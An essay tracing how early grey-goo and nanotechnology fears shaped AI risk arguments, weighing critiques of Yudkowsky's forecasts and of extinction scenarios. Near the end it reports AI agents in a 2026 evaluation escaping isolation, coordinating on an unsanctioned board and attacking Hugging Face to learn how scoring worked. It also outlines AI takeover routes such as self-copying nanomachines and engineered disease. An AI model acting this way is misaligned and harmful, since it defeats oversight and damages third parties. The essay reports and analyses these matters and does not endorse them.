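Yudkowsky (1999), in *The Plan to Singularity*, estimated that nanotechnology would arrive in about 2010, AI in 2020 and uploading (copying a human mind into a computer) in 2040, if work on each continued at its current rate and no other breakthrough came first. If nobody intervened, he expected nanotechnology to arrive first and the world to end in a war fought with it. He thought grey goo could also kill everyone, but that war was "far more likely, and far more deadly". He considered uploading too far behind to catch up, but AI was only ten years behind, and more money and programmers could speed it up. He therefore aimed to finish a self-improving "seed AI" by 2010, and preferably by 2005, but neither AI nor nanotechnology arrived on schedule.

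Yudkowsky hoped to be "the Drexler of transhuman AI" and thought Drexler's endorsement might help the project. Drexler soon gave it. At the front of Yudkowsky (2001), *Creating Friendly AI 1.0*, a near-book-length design for a benevolent AI, Drexler praises the Singularity Institute for starting to fill "one of the greatest remaining blank spots" in the picture of humanity's future.

By then Yudkowsky had a more careful argument for putting AI first, which was that success in building safe AI would reduce the danger from nanotechnology more than success with safe nanotechnology would reduce the danger from AI. The philosopher Nick Bostrom argued the same in a 2002 paper on existential risks, meaning risks of human extinction or of a permanent loss of humanity's potential. He wrote that a superintelligence would shorten the dangerous period between the first harmful replicators and adequate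 defences. A satirical post on the Effective Altruism Forum, *Is rushing friendly AI our best hope of preventing grey goo*, quotes both men and includes an appeal for $1 million a year in donations to fund the work.

The argument is better than the satire suggests, though incomplete. Suppose AI has the same probability *a* of killing everyone whenever it arrives, nanotechnology has a probability *n* of doing so if it arrives first, and a safe AI would remove the danger from nanotechnology. Humanity then survives with probability 1 − *a* if AI comes first and (1 − *n*)(1 − *a*) if nanotechnology does. Survival is therefore more likely with AI first whenever *n* is above zero.

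But this assumes that hurrying does not make the AI more dangerous. If *n* is 50 per cent and *a* is 20 per cent, waiting gives a 40 per cent chance of survival, so rushing improves the odds as long as the rushed AI's own risk stays below 60 per cent. If nanotechnology is not coming, *n* is zero, and any risk added by hurrying only lowers the chance of survival. The case for speed therefore depended heavily on the forecast for nanotechnology.

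### How Yudkowsky changed his mind about AI

In 2001 Yudkowsky did not yet think of AI mainly as a threat. He accepted that a badly designed AI could cause extinction, but saw no good reason for a friendly one not to become superintelligent as fast as it could. In *The Magnitude of His Own Folly* (Yudkowsky, 2008), he admits that even after he took nanotechnology seriously as a cause of extinction, he believed that an AI would be too smart to go wrong. In late 2002 he looked back at his 1997 designs, saw that they would have been lethal if they had worked, and decided to stop. The LessWrong Wiki's *Yudkowsky's Coming of Age* dates the whole change to roughly 2000–2003.

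He credits the change to an insight about optimisation. His worry about nanotechnology had given him the idea that a technology could end humanity, and it had also given him a reason to build AI quickly. He came to believe that AI is dangerous by default later and for a different reason, and that belief led him to the opposite policy. Anyone who describes AI risk as the grey goo argument applied to a new technology has to explain why fear of grey goo made the most influential early advocate of concern about AI risk want AI sooner.

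### The two sets of guidelines

In June 2001, a year after Foresight published its rules for replicators, the Singularity Institute published "Guidelines on Friendly AI". *Critique of the SIAI Guidelines on Friendly AI* (Hibbard, 2003) discusses the institute's recommendations on how an AI should revise its highest goals, interpret its programmers' intentions and model the process that created it. None of these resembles Foresight's rules about artificial fuel or encrypted blueprints, so despite the title and timing, the contents don't suggest that the institute borrowed from Foresight.

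*Creating Friendly AI*, which served as background to the institute's guidelines, mentions Foresight's rules only as a contrast. Yudkowsky wrote that an inspector can check fairly easily whether a replicator's blueprint is encrypted, but he questioned how anyone could check that an AI's programmers had not deceived themselves about its goals. He concluded that regulation would not work and preferred to rely on the most advanced projects having the brightest researchers. Bill Hibbard, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin, replied that corporations and governments would own the most powerful systems and choose their goals, whatever the researchers wanted. Hibbard was right about who would own them. Both institutes were wary of government control, but this was common among technologists in California, so it is poor evidence that one copied the other.

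### How AI overtook nanotechnology

Bostrom's 2002 paper listed eleven ways humanity might suddenly go extinct, roughly in order of probability. He put deliberate misuse of nanotechnology first, badly programmed superintelligence fourth and accidental grey goo sixth. Like Freitas two years earlier, he was more worried about malice than about accidents.

In 2008 Anders Sandberg and Bostrom surveyed participants at a conference on global catastrophic risks in Oxford. The median respondent gave molecular nanotechnology weapons a 5 per cent chance of causing human extinction before 2100, the same as superintelligent AI, and gave a nanotechnology accident 0.5 per cent. For a disaster that killed at least a million people, the median estimates were 25 per cent for nanotechnology weapons and 10 per cent for AI. The poll was informal and its respondents had chosen to attend such a conference, so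 it is useful as a record of their beliefs rather than as a measure of the risks.

Later accounts of existential risk no longer put nanotechnology on a par with AI. In *The Precipice* (2020), the philosopher Toby Ord put the risk of existential catastrophe from unaligned AI at 1 in 10 over the next century, but gave no separate figure for nanotechnology. In 2023, hundreds of AI researchers and executives signed a one-sentence warning about extinction that compared AI to pandemics and nuclear war.

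Drexler's 1986 book already discussed AI, and Bostrom put it near the top of his 2002 list, while both still thought nanotechnology looked promising. These dates count against a charge a critic might make, that the same people turned to AI because they needed a new catastrophe to warn about when the old one didn't happen. AI then advanced quickly while molecular manufacturing barely progressed, and a sensible ranking should have changed in response. We can't tell from the lists whether the original numbers were any good.

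### Drexler and Foresight turn to AI

Drexler later joined the Future of Humanity Institute, the Oxford research centre that Bostrom directed. In *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019) he argued that advanced AI need not be a single agent with its own goals. He expected it to be a large collection of services, each doing a bounded task, and thought these services could automate AI research without any one system rewriting itself.

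Drexler's argument about AI is very similar to his revised argument about grey goo, with services in place of the nanofactory and the self-improving agent in place of the replicator. But the economic half of the argument is weaker for AI, because many customers want an AI that can work for hours without supervision.

Foresight has moved in the same direction. It offered grants for AI safety research in 2025 and 2026, and it now supports work on AI alongside its older interests in nanotechnology and longevity. This support confirms that the two communities still overlap, but it is weak evidence that one grew out of the other, since by then AI safety had many other funders and institutions.

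### What the ancestry is worth

The astrophysicist Adam Becker treats this shared history as a reason for suspicion. In *More Everything Forever* (2025) he attacks what he calls "the ideology of technological salvation", the belief that technology will solve every problem and even defeat death. Richard Jones, the physicist who doubted Drexler's mechanical designs, reviewed the book in *The enduring appeal of superintelligence, superabundance, and eternal life* and recalled a 2005 Foresight weekend in San Francisco, where he had gone to argue that nanotechnology should learn from biology. People were friendly, but he felt uncomfortable in "a large congregation whose belief system I didn't share". Most attendees expected nanotechnology to end scarcity, disease and old age, and intelligent machines to merge with humanity or surpass it. The audience included dot-com millionaires, senior figures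 from the military-industrial complex and "the odd congressman".

Jones connects that world to the blogs where the rationalist movement grew, and the record from 2000 supports his claim that some of the same people were in both. He is a long-standing but fair opponent of Drexler's programme, who thinks the American scientific establishment treated Drexler badly and calls him "interestingly wrong". His account is good evidence of the mood at Foresight, but it can't show that the fear of AI began there, and that fear is much older.

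Samuel Butler warned in 1863 that machines might replace humans as the dominant beings on Earth. Alan Turing said in 1951 that we should expect intelligent machines to take control at some stage. The statistician I. J. Good described in 1965 how a machine that could design better machines would set off an "intelligence explosion", and by 1970 he was warning that switching such a machine off might not work. The roboticist Hans Moravec set out the argument for rushing to AI as protection from other dangers in a 1988 book. The novelist and mathematician Vernor Vinge argued in 1993 that a superintelligence would escape any physical confinement.

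Some of these people also had ties to Foresight. Vinge spoke at its gatherings, and Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of academic AI, wrote the foreword to *Engines of Creation*. But much of today's technical work on safety, such as training models on human feedback, came from ordinary machine-learning research and has no obvious roots in nanotechnology. Foresight was one place where older ideas about AI found an audience, and it was an important one for Yudkowsky.

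Even if the whole field had begun in that hotel in Palo Alto, its claims could still be true. Whether people can control a very capable AI depends on how such systems behave, and researchers can test some of that directly. The history is more useful for finding assumptions that researchers took from nanotechnology and may not have checked since. In 2001 Yudkowsky wrote that an AI able to crack protein folding could have nanotechnology as soon as commercial laboratories had made the DNA and turned it into protein. AI has since met that condition, and laboratories still offer those services, but nobody has obtained an assembler this way.

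## What the episode is taken to show about AI risk

Critics of the AI safety community cite several of its failed expectations about nanotechnology to support four independent arguments. Some say that people who were wrong about nanotechnology deserve less trust about AI. Others say that talk of doom is a kind of hype, that stories of extinction by AI depend on machines nobody can build, or that concern about remote dangers distracts from present ones.

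### The 2010 forecast

The Guardian's *If Anyone Builds it, Everyone Dies review* (2025) reports that Yudkowsky once claimed nanotechnology would destroy humanity "no later than 2010", but in the original essay, which he last revised when he was about 20, 2010 was his guess for when nanotechnology would arrive. He expected destruction to follow by default, but at a later date. In *Major Technologies* (1999), an email to a discussion list, Yudkowsky named grey goo and a nuclear war provoked by nanotechnology as the most probable ways for humanity to die. He wrote that "one way or the other" it should all be over by 2025, or by 2040 at the latest.

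His grounds for choosing 2010 were weak. Laboratories could already make any DNA sequence, and microscope probes could position single atoms and had just begun to form bonds between them. The two estimates he had were both later than 2010. He believed Drexler's own was 2013, and he remembered a graph on which the smallest controllable piece of matter would shrink to the size of an atom in about 2035, but he disregarded the graph as out of date.

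Ben Garfinkel, in *On deference and Yudkowsky's AI risk estimates* (2022), made this forecast his first example of the dramatic predictions that he thought Yudkowsky had made with too much confidence. He was replying to readers who had become frightened because Yudkowsky now thought AI was virtually certain to kill everyone, and he argued that a forecaster's record shows how far to trust the forecaster. In 2001, Yudkowsky also expected his own small team to build a transhuman AI, probably around 2008 or 2010. In a 2008 debate with Robin Hanson, he pictured a few programmers with modest computing power making an AI that would rewrite itself and transform the world economy within about a week. Garfinkel concluded that people should give Yudkowsky's estimates no more weight than those of anyone else who is smart and has thought about AI risk for a long time.

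Garfinkel called his examples "cherry-picked" and said that a full survey would look better for Yudkowsky. He also conceded that it might be unfair to bring up something Yudkowsky wrote at 20. On his website, Yudkowsky tells visitors to treat anything he wrote in 2001 or earlier as the work of a different person, and one defender compared the forecast to a bad high-school essay. Garfinkel didn't accept the comparison, because few people of that age decide that a new technology will probably kill everyone within a decade or so and then found an organisation to deal with it. Garfinkel is right, because the forecast was the basis of Yudkowsky's plans for several years and closely resembles what Yudkowsky now believes about AI.

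A better reply came from a commenter who argued that nobody breaks new ground without some bad misses, so "a mixed track record is the price of entry". On this view, most people with no embarrassing forecasts have never made a bold one, and Yudkowsky took AI risk seriously long before most researchers did. That is a good reason to read his arguments but a poor reason to adopt his probabilities, a distinction Garfinkel drew in response. The commenter agreed that Yudkowsky tends to be overconfident.

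Yudkowsky claimed in 1999 that nanotechnology would arrive soon and that its arrival would probably end in disaster. The first claim was wrong, but nobody has tested the second, because there has been no molecular manufacturing to misuse. The failed forecast is therefore direct evidence that he was too confident about dates, but only indirect evidence about his judgement of what a powerful technology does once it exists.

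Even a complete loss of trust in Yudkowsky should have only a limited effect on a reader's estimate of AI risk. Suppose a reader puts the chance of an AI catastrophe at 10 per cent after weighing the arguments, then raises it to 30 per cent because Yudkowsky is so sure. Learning about 2010 should bring the figure back towards 10, but not below it, unless the arguments the reader weighed also came from him and depended on the same habits of thought. The Guardian's reviewer similarly concedes that someone can be "a serial doom-monger, and still be right".

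The 2010 forecast failed because the technology never came. Some defenders appeal to survivorship, arguing that anyone who checks old predictions of human extinction must find that they all failed, since a correct one would have left nobody to check. This is true, but it doesn't excuse the 2010 forecast, because people would have been around to notice if nanotechnology had arrived on time and had proved harmless or killed only some of us.

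### Grey goo as hype

In *Techno-pipe dreams*, an essay for the magazine Aeon, the science writer Philip Ball compares Joy's alarm in 2000 with the warnings about AI now coming from Silicon Valley. He calls grey goo "the golem" of the late 1990s and compares it with today's superintelligent AI. The same vision of nanotechnology came with promises of cheap solar power, cures for cancer and digital immortality. Ball is more interested in the culture that produced the forecasts than in any one forecaster. The essay's subtitle is a plea not to fall again for Silicon Valley's "magical thinking".

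This works as an argument about risk only if the promises and the warnings depend on the same fantasy, so that both fail together. That was true of nanotechnology, where both the abundance and the grey goo required a machine that could build anything, including a copy of itself, and no such machine appeared. Whether it is true of AI depends on what AI systems can do, which can't be determined by comparing speeches about the two technologies.

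The Substack essay *Nanotechnology was the AI of the 2000s. What can we learn?* makes the comparison more carefully. Its author, who studied nanotechnology at university, argues that the field succeeded, but not in the form the public had pictured, a tiny machine placing atoms one by one. The successes came from chemistry and materials science, and include the quantum dots in television screens, the fatty particles that carry mRNA vaccines into cells, and ever smaller transistors. Manufacturers could drop the word "nano" and keep selling the products. The US government had spent a little over $45 billion on the field since 2001, slowly enough that nobody needed a quick return.

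The author doubts that AI could shed its image as easily as nanotechnology did. The chatbots that impress the public by talking like people are also the products that companies sell, and the field's name leads people to expect intelligence. AI also has at least ten times as much money behind it, most of it private. The author expects prices to crash if investors stop believing in human-level AI, but explicitly does not predict that AI will fail.

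Grey goo was a warning about a hypothetical self-copying assembler, which had almost nothing to do with the screens and vaccines that people eventually bought. Warnings about AI concern more capable versions of a product already in use, which weakens the case for treating AI risk as hype.

Some AI misbehaviour has already happened. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was running in a cybersecurity evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. METR, an independent evaluator, found that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated had communicated on an unsanctioned message board (*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration...*, August 2026). About 700 of them joined the attack. Their main motive seems to have been to learn how the evaluation was scored.

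This was a failure of containment in a real system, involving hundreds of agents. It was far from an attempt to kill anyone, and it doesn't show that a more capable system would make one. Still, there was no comparable incident with grey goo, because nobody had built a replicator like the one Drexler imagined in a bottle of chemicals.

The experts are also on the other side this time. In 2003 the best-known scientist in nanotechnology told the public that the dangerous machine could not exist. In September 2026 Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, called for AI development to slow down. Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Elon Musk backed the call. Musk had once dismissed nanotechnology as "100% synonymous with bs", so he does not believe in every frightening technology. In November 2026 Amodei proposed in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that governments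 should be able to block risky training.

Smalley had funding to protect when he denied that grey goo was a danger, while the heads of AI companies may benefit from saying that AI is dangerous. Warning that a product could overpower humanity also advertises it, and strict rules can keep out smaller competitors. *AI leaders beg* (Axios, December 2026) reported that David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, had called Amodei's plan "regulatory capture". Neither Smalley's denial nor the executives' warnings should count for much without supporting technical evidence. Still, anyone who dismisses AI risk as an outsiders' fantasy, as many chemists dismissed grey goo, has to explain why so many insiders now share the concern.

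### Diamondoid bacteria

Yudkowsky's 2022 essay *AGI Ruin* describes how a superintelligent AI might kill everyone with "diamondoid bacteria", microscopic machines made of stiff, diamond-like material that copy themselves using sunlight and elements from the air. The AI would start much as he had described in 2001, by ordering DNA and having it made into proteins. It would use the proteins to build a crude molecular factory and then better ones. The finished machines would spread on the jet stream, enter people's blood and strike on a timer.

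This scenario is close to Freitas's "gray dust" with an intelligent designer behind it, and critics of Drexler's programme recognised it. The philosopher Émile Torres called the idea "patently ridiculous" and cited it as a reason to dismiss AI risk. Philip Moriarty, the experimenter who had given up on diamond, said that "marauding swarms of nanobots won't be with us anytime soon." Yudkowsky later preferred the term "covalently bonded" bacteria, because "diamondoid" made people focus on the fact that nobody knew how to build with diamond. The new term was no clearer, since ordinary bacteria are full of covalent bonds. He seems to have meant machines held together by strong bonds where proteins rely on weak ones.

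*For FAI*, a forum post by a reader who took AI risk more seriously than nanotechnology, bases the objection on probability. Each detail added to a story makes it less likely, even though the story can feel more convincing. "AI and molecular nanotechnology" cannot be more probable than AI alone, so the post argues that tying the two together damages AI researchers' credibility without any benefit to them.

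Doubts about molecular machines weaken the case for AI risk more if a hostile superintelligence would need the machines to win than if they are one route among several. Let *p* be the chance that it could obtain the machines and win with them, and *q* the chance that it could win by other means. If the two are independent, its chance of winning is 1 − (1 − *p*)(1 − *q*). When *q* is zero, this equals *p*, so a reader who rejects nanobots can stop worrying. But if *q* is 90 per cent, cutting *p* from 50 per cent to zero only lowers the total from 95 to 90 per cent, and the dispute about diamond matters little.

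Yudkowsky now takes the second view. He and Nate Soares, the president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* in 2025. In an online supplement, *Nanotechnology and Protein Synthesis*, they write that their guess about nanotechnology "isn't critical to the argument". They deliberately gave the AI in the book's takeover story no general ability to build with atomic precision.

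They still think the technology is feasible, though. In the supplement they argue that living cells already show it can work, since an alga is a solar-powered factory about a micron wide that can double its numbers in less than a day. They also argue that biology is far from the physical limit. Evolution can only keep changes that help at every step, and it builds mostly with proteins, which weak forces hold in shape, whereas an engineer can design a whole mechanism at once and use stronger materials. As an example, they cite a 1998 design by Freitas for an artificial red blood cell, a tiny pressure vessel that would deliver 236 times as much oxygen as the natural kind. They admit that his exact design might well not work, but reply that engineering needs only one successful route.

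All of this supports the claim that better molecular machines are possible. The supplement is weakest on the harder question of how fast an AI could get them. Yudkowsky and Soares say the task "seems mostly like a cognitive challenge" and that the testing phase need not be long. Yudkowsky believed much the same in 1999, when he wrote that 100 kilobytes of information from the future would be enough to give us nanotechnology overnight. The recent mechanosynthesis experiments are evidence against this, since their results were hard to calculate in advance. A superintelligence might calculate far better than the researchers did, but it would still need some experiments, and nobody knows how many. Epoch AI's *The missing half of AI futurism debates* proposes estimating how much time and what resources a specified AI would need to develop a given technology, and says almost nobody is doing this.

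That leaves *q*, the chance of winning without such machines. Cold Takes' *AI Could Defeat All of Us Combined* argues that AIs no cleverer than people could still come to outnumber us and control more resources, and would then have the advantage if they acted together. They could use existing weapons, such as drones, cyberattacks and engineered diseases. An analysis in Scientific American is more sceptical about extinction. It considers nuclear weapons and the mass production of chemicals that would overheat the planet, and finds that each method would be "immensely challenging" and could not happen by accident. The AI would need, among other things, to adopt extinction as a goal and gain control of the weapons or factories. The two analyses are more compatible than they look, because an AI could take power from humanity without killing everyone.

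Doubts about nanotechnology weaken the case for sudden extinction by AI much more than the case for a gradual loss of control. An AI that kills its human workforce must keep the power stations and chip factories running without people. Self-copying molecular machines would solve that problem at once, so scenarios in which everyone dies without warning rely heavily on them. Without such machines, the AI would need robots that can do physical work, and Asterisk's *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?* describes how hard it still is to give a robot a human sense of touch. Picking up an object without crushing it is harder for a robot than dancing. Until it had robots capable of this work, the AI would have a reason to keep people alive, and people would have more time to notice and respond.

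### Crowding out present harms

Alfred Nordmann, a philosopher at the Technical University of Darmstadt, objected to speculative scenarios whether or not they might come true. In *If and Then: A Critique of Speculative NanoEthics* (2007), he examined arguments that begin with a possible technology ("if we could one day do this") and move to a moral problem that demands attention now. He wrote that the writer has dropped the "if" by the second half of the sentence and treats an imagined future as though it were on its way. Nordmann regarded ethical concern as a scarce resource and thought that philosophers were wasting it on incredible futures while real developments went unexamined. His main targets were claims about human enhancement, but grey goo fits the pattern well.

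Foresight's first rules, which left out the hazard of inhaled nanoparticles, are a good example for Nordmann. Drexler's complaint in 2004 that grey goo was a distraction does not add support, because the molecular weapons he wanted people to discuss instead were just as hypothetical. Nordmann would have regarded that as swapping one "if" for another. Drexler was complaining that people were worrying about the wrong future, which is consistent with worrying about the future a great deal.

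In *The Future of Humanity*, Nick Bostrom answered a related argument by the policy scholars Michael Crow and Daniel Sarewitz, whose writing on preparing for nanotechnology he read as giving up on prediction. Bostrom agreed that technology forecasts are notoriously unreliable, but thought it misguided to do without them, because every plan contains assumptions about the future and it is better to state and criticise those assumptions. This is a sound reply to anyone who would ban speculation, but it doesn't answer Nordmann's point about proportion, since a community can state its assumptions openly and still spend too much of its time on unlikely ones.

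In 2025 the political scientists Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi reported survey experiments testing whether worry about one AI risk drives out worry about another. The experiments involved more than 10,000 people in the US and Britain. Reading about existential risk from AI made people more concerned about catastrophe but no less concerned about present harms such as bias and misinformation. This counts against the idea that public concern is a fixed quantity. The experiments didn't measure effects on research budgets or parliamentary time, which are more limited than concern.

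Nordmann's argument also loses force as hypothetical scenarios come true. In 2007, an ethicist who wrote about self-copying machines was neglecting the real products of nanotechnology. But AI agents escaped their controls in July 2026, so ethicists who write about such escapes are now addressing something that has happened.

Andrew Maynard, who studies technology and society at Arizona State University, draws a more hopeful lesson. In a 2023 commentary in *Nature Nanotechnology*, he and Sean Dudley held up nanotechnology as a model for AI because its developers had involved social scientists, campaigners, regulators and members of the public in discussing risks while the field was still young. The US law behind the National Research Council's study also called for citizens' panels. Maynard and Dudley worried that AI was developing with much less outside involvement, and that companies and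 a small group of experts were making the decisions.

The effect of the engagement is hard to judge. Nanotechnology avoided a large public backlash, but it might have done so anyway, since it turned out to yield ordinary products such as sunscreens and computer chips. Conditions were also easier than they are for AI. Governments funded much of the research and could require public discussion in return, whereas private investors fund most AI development and want quick results. Nobody could build an assembler, so the citizens' panels never had to decide whether to stop a company that was close to finishing one.
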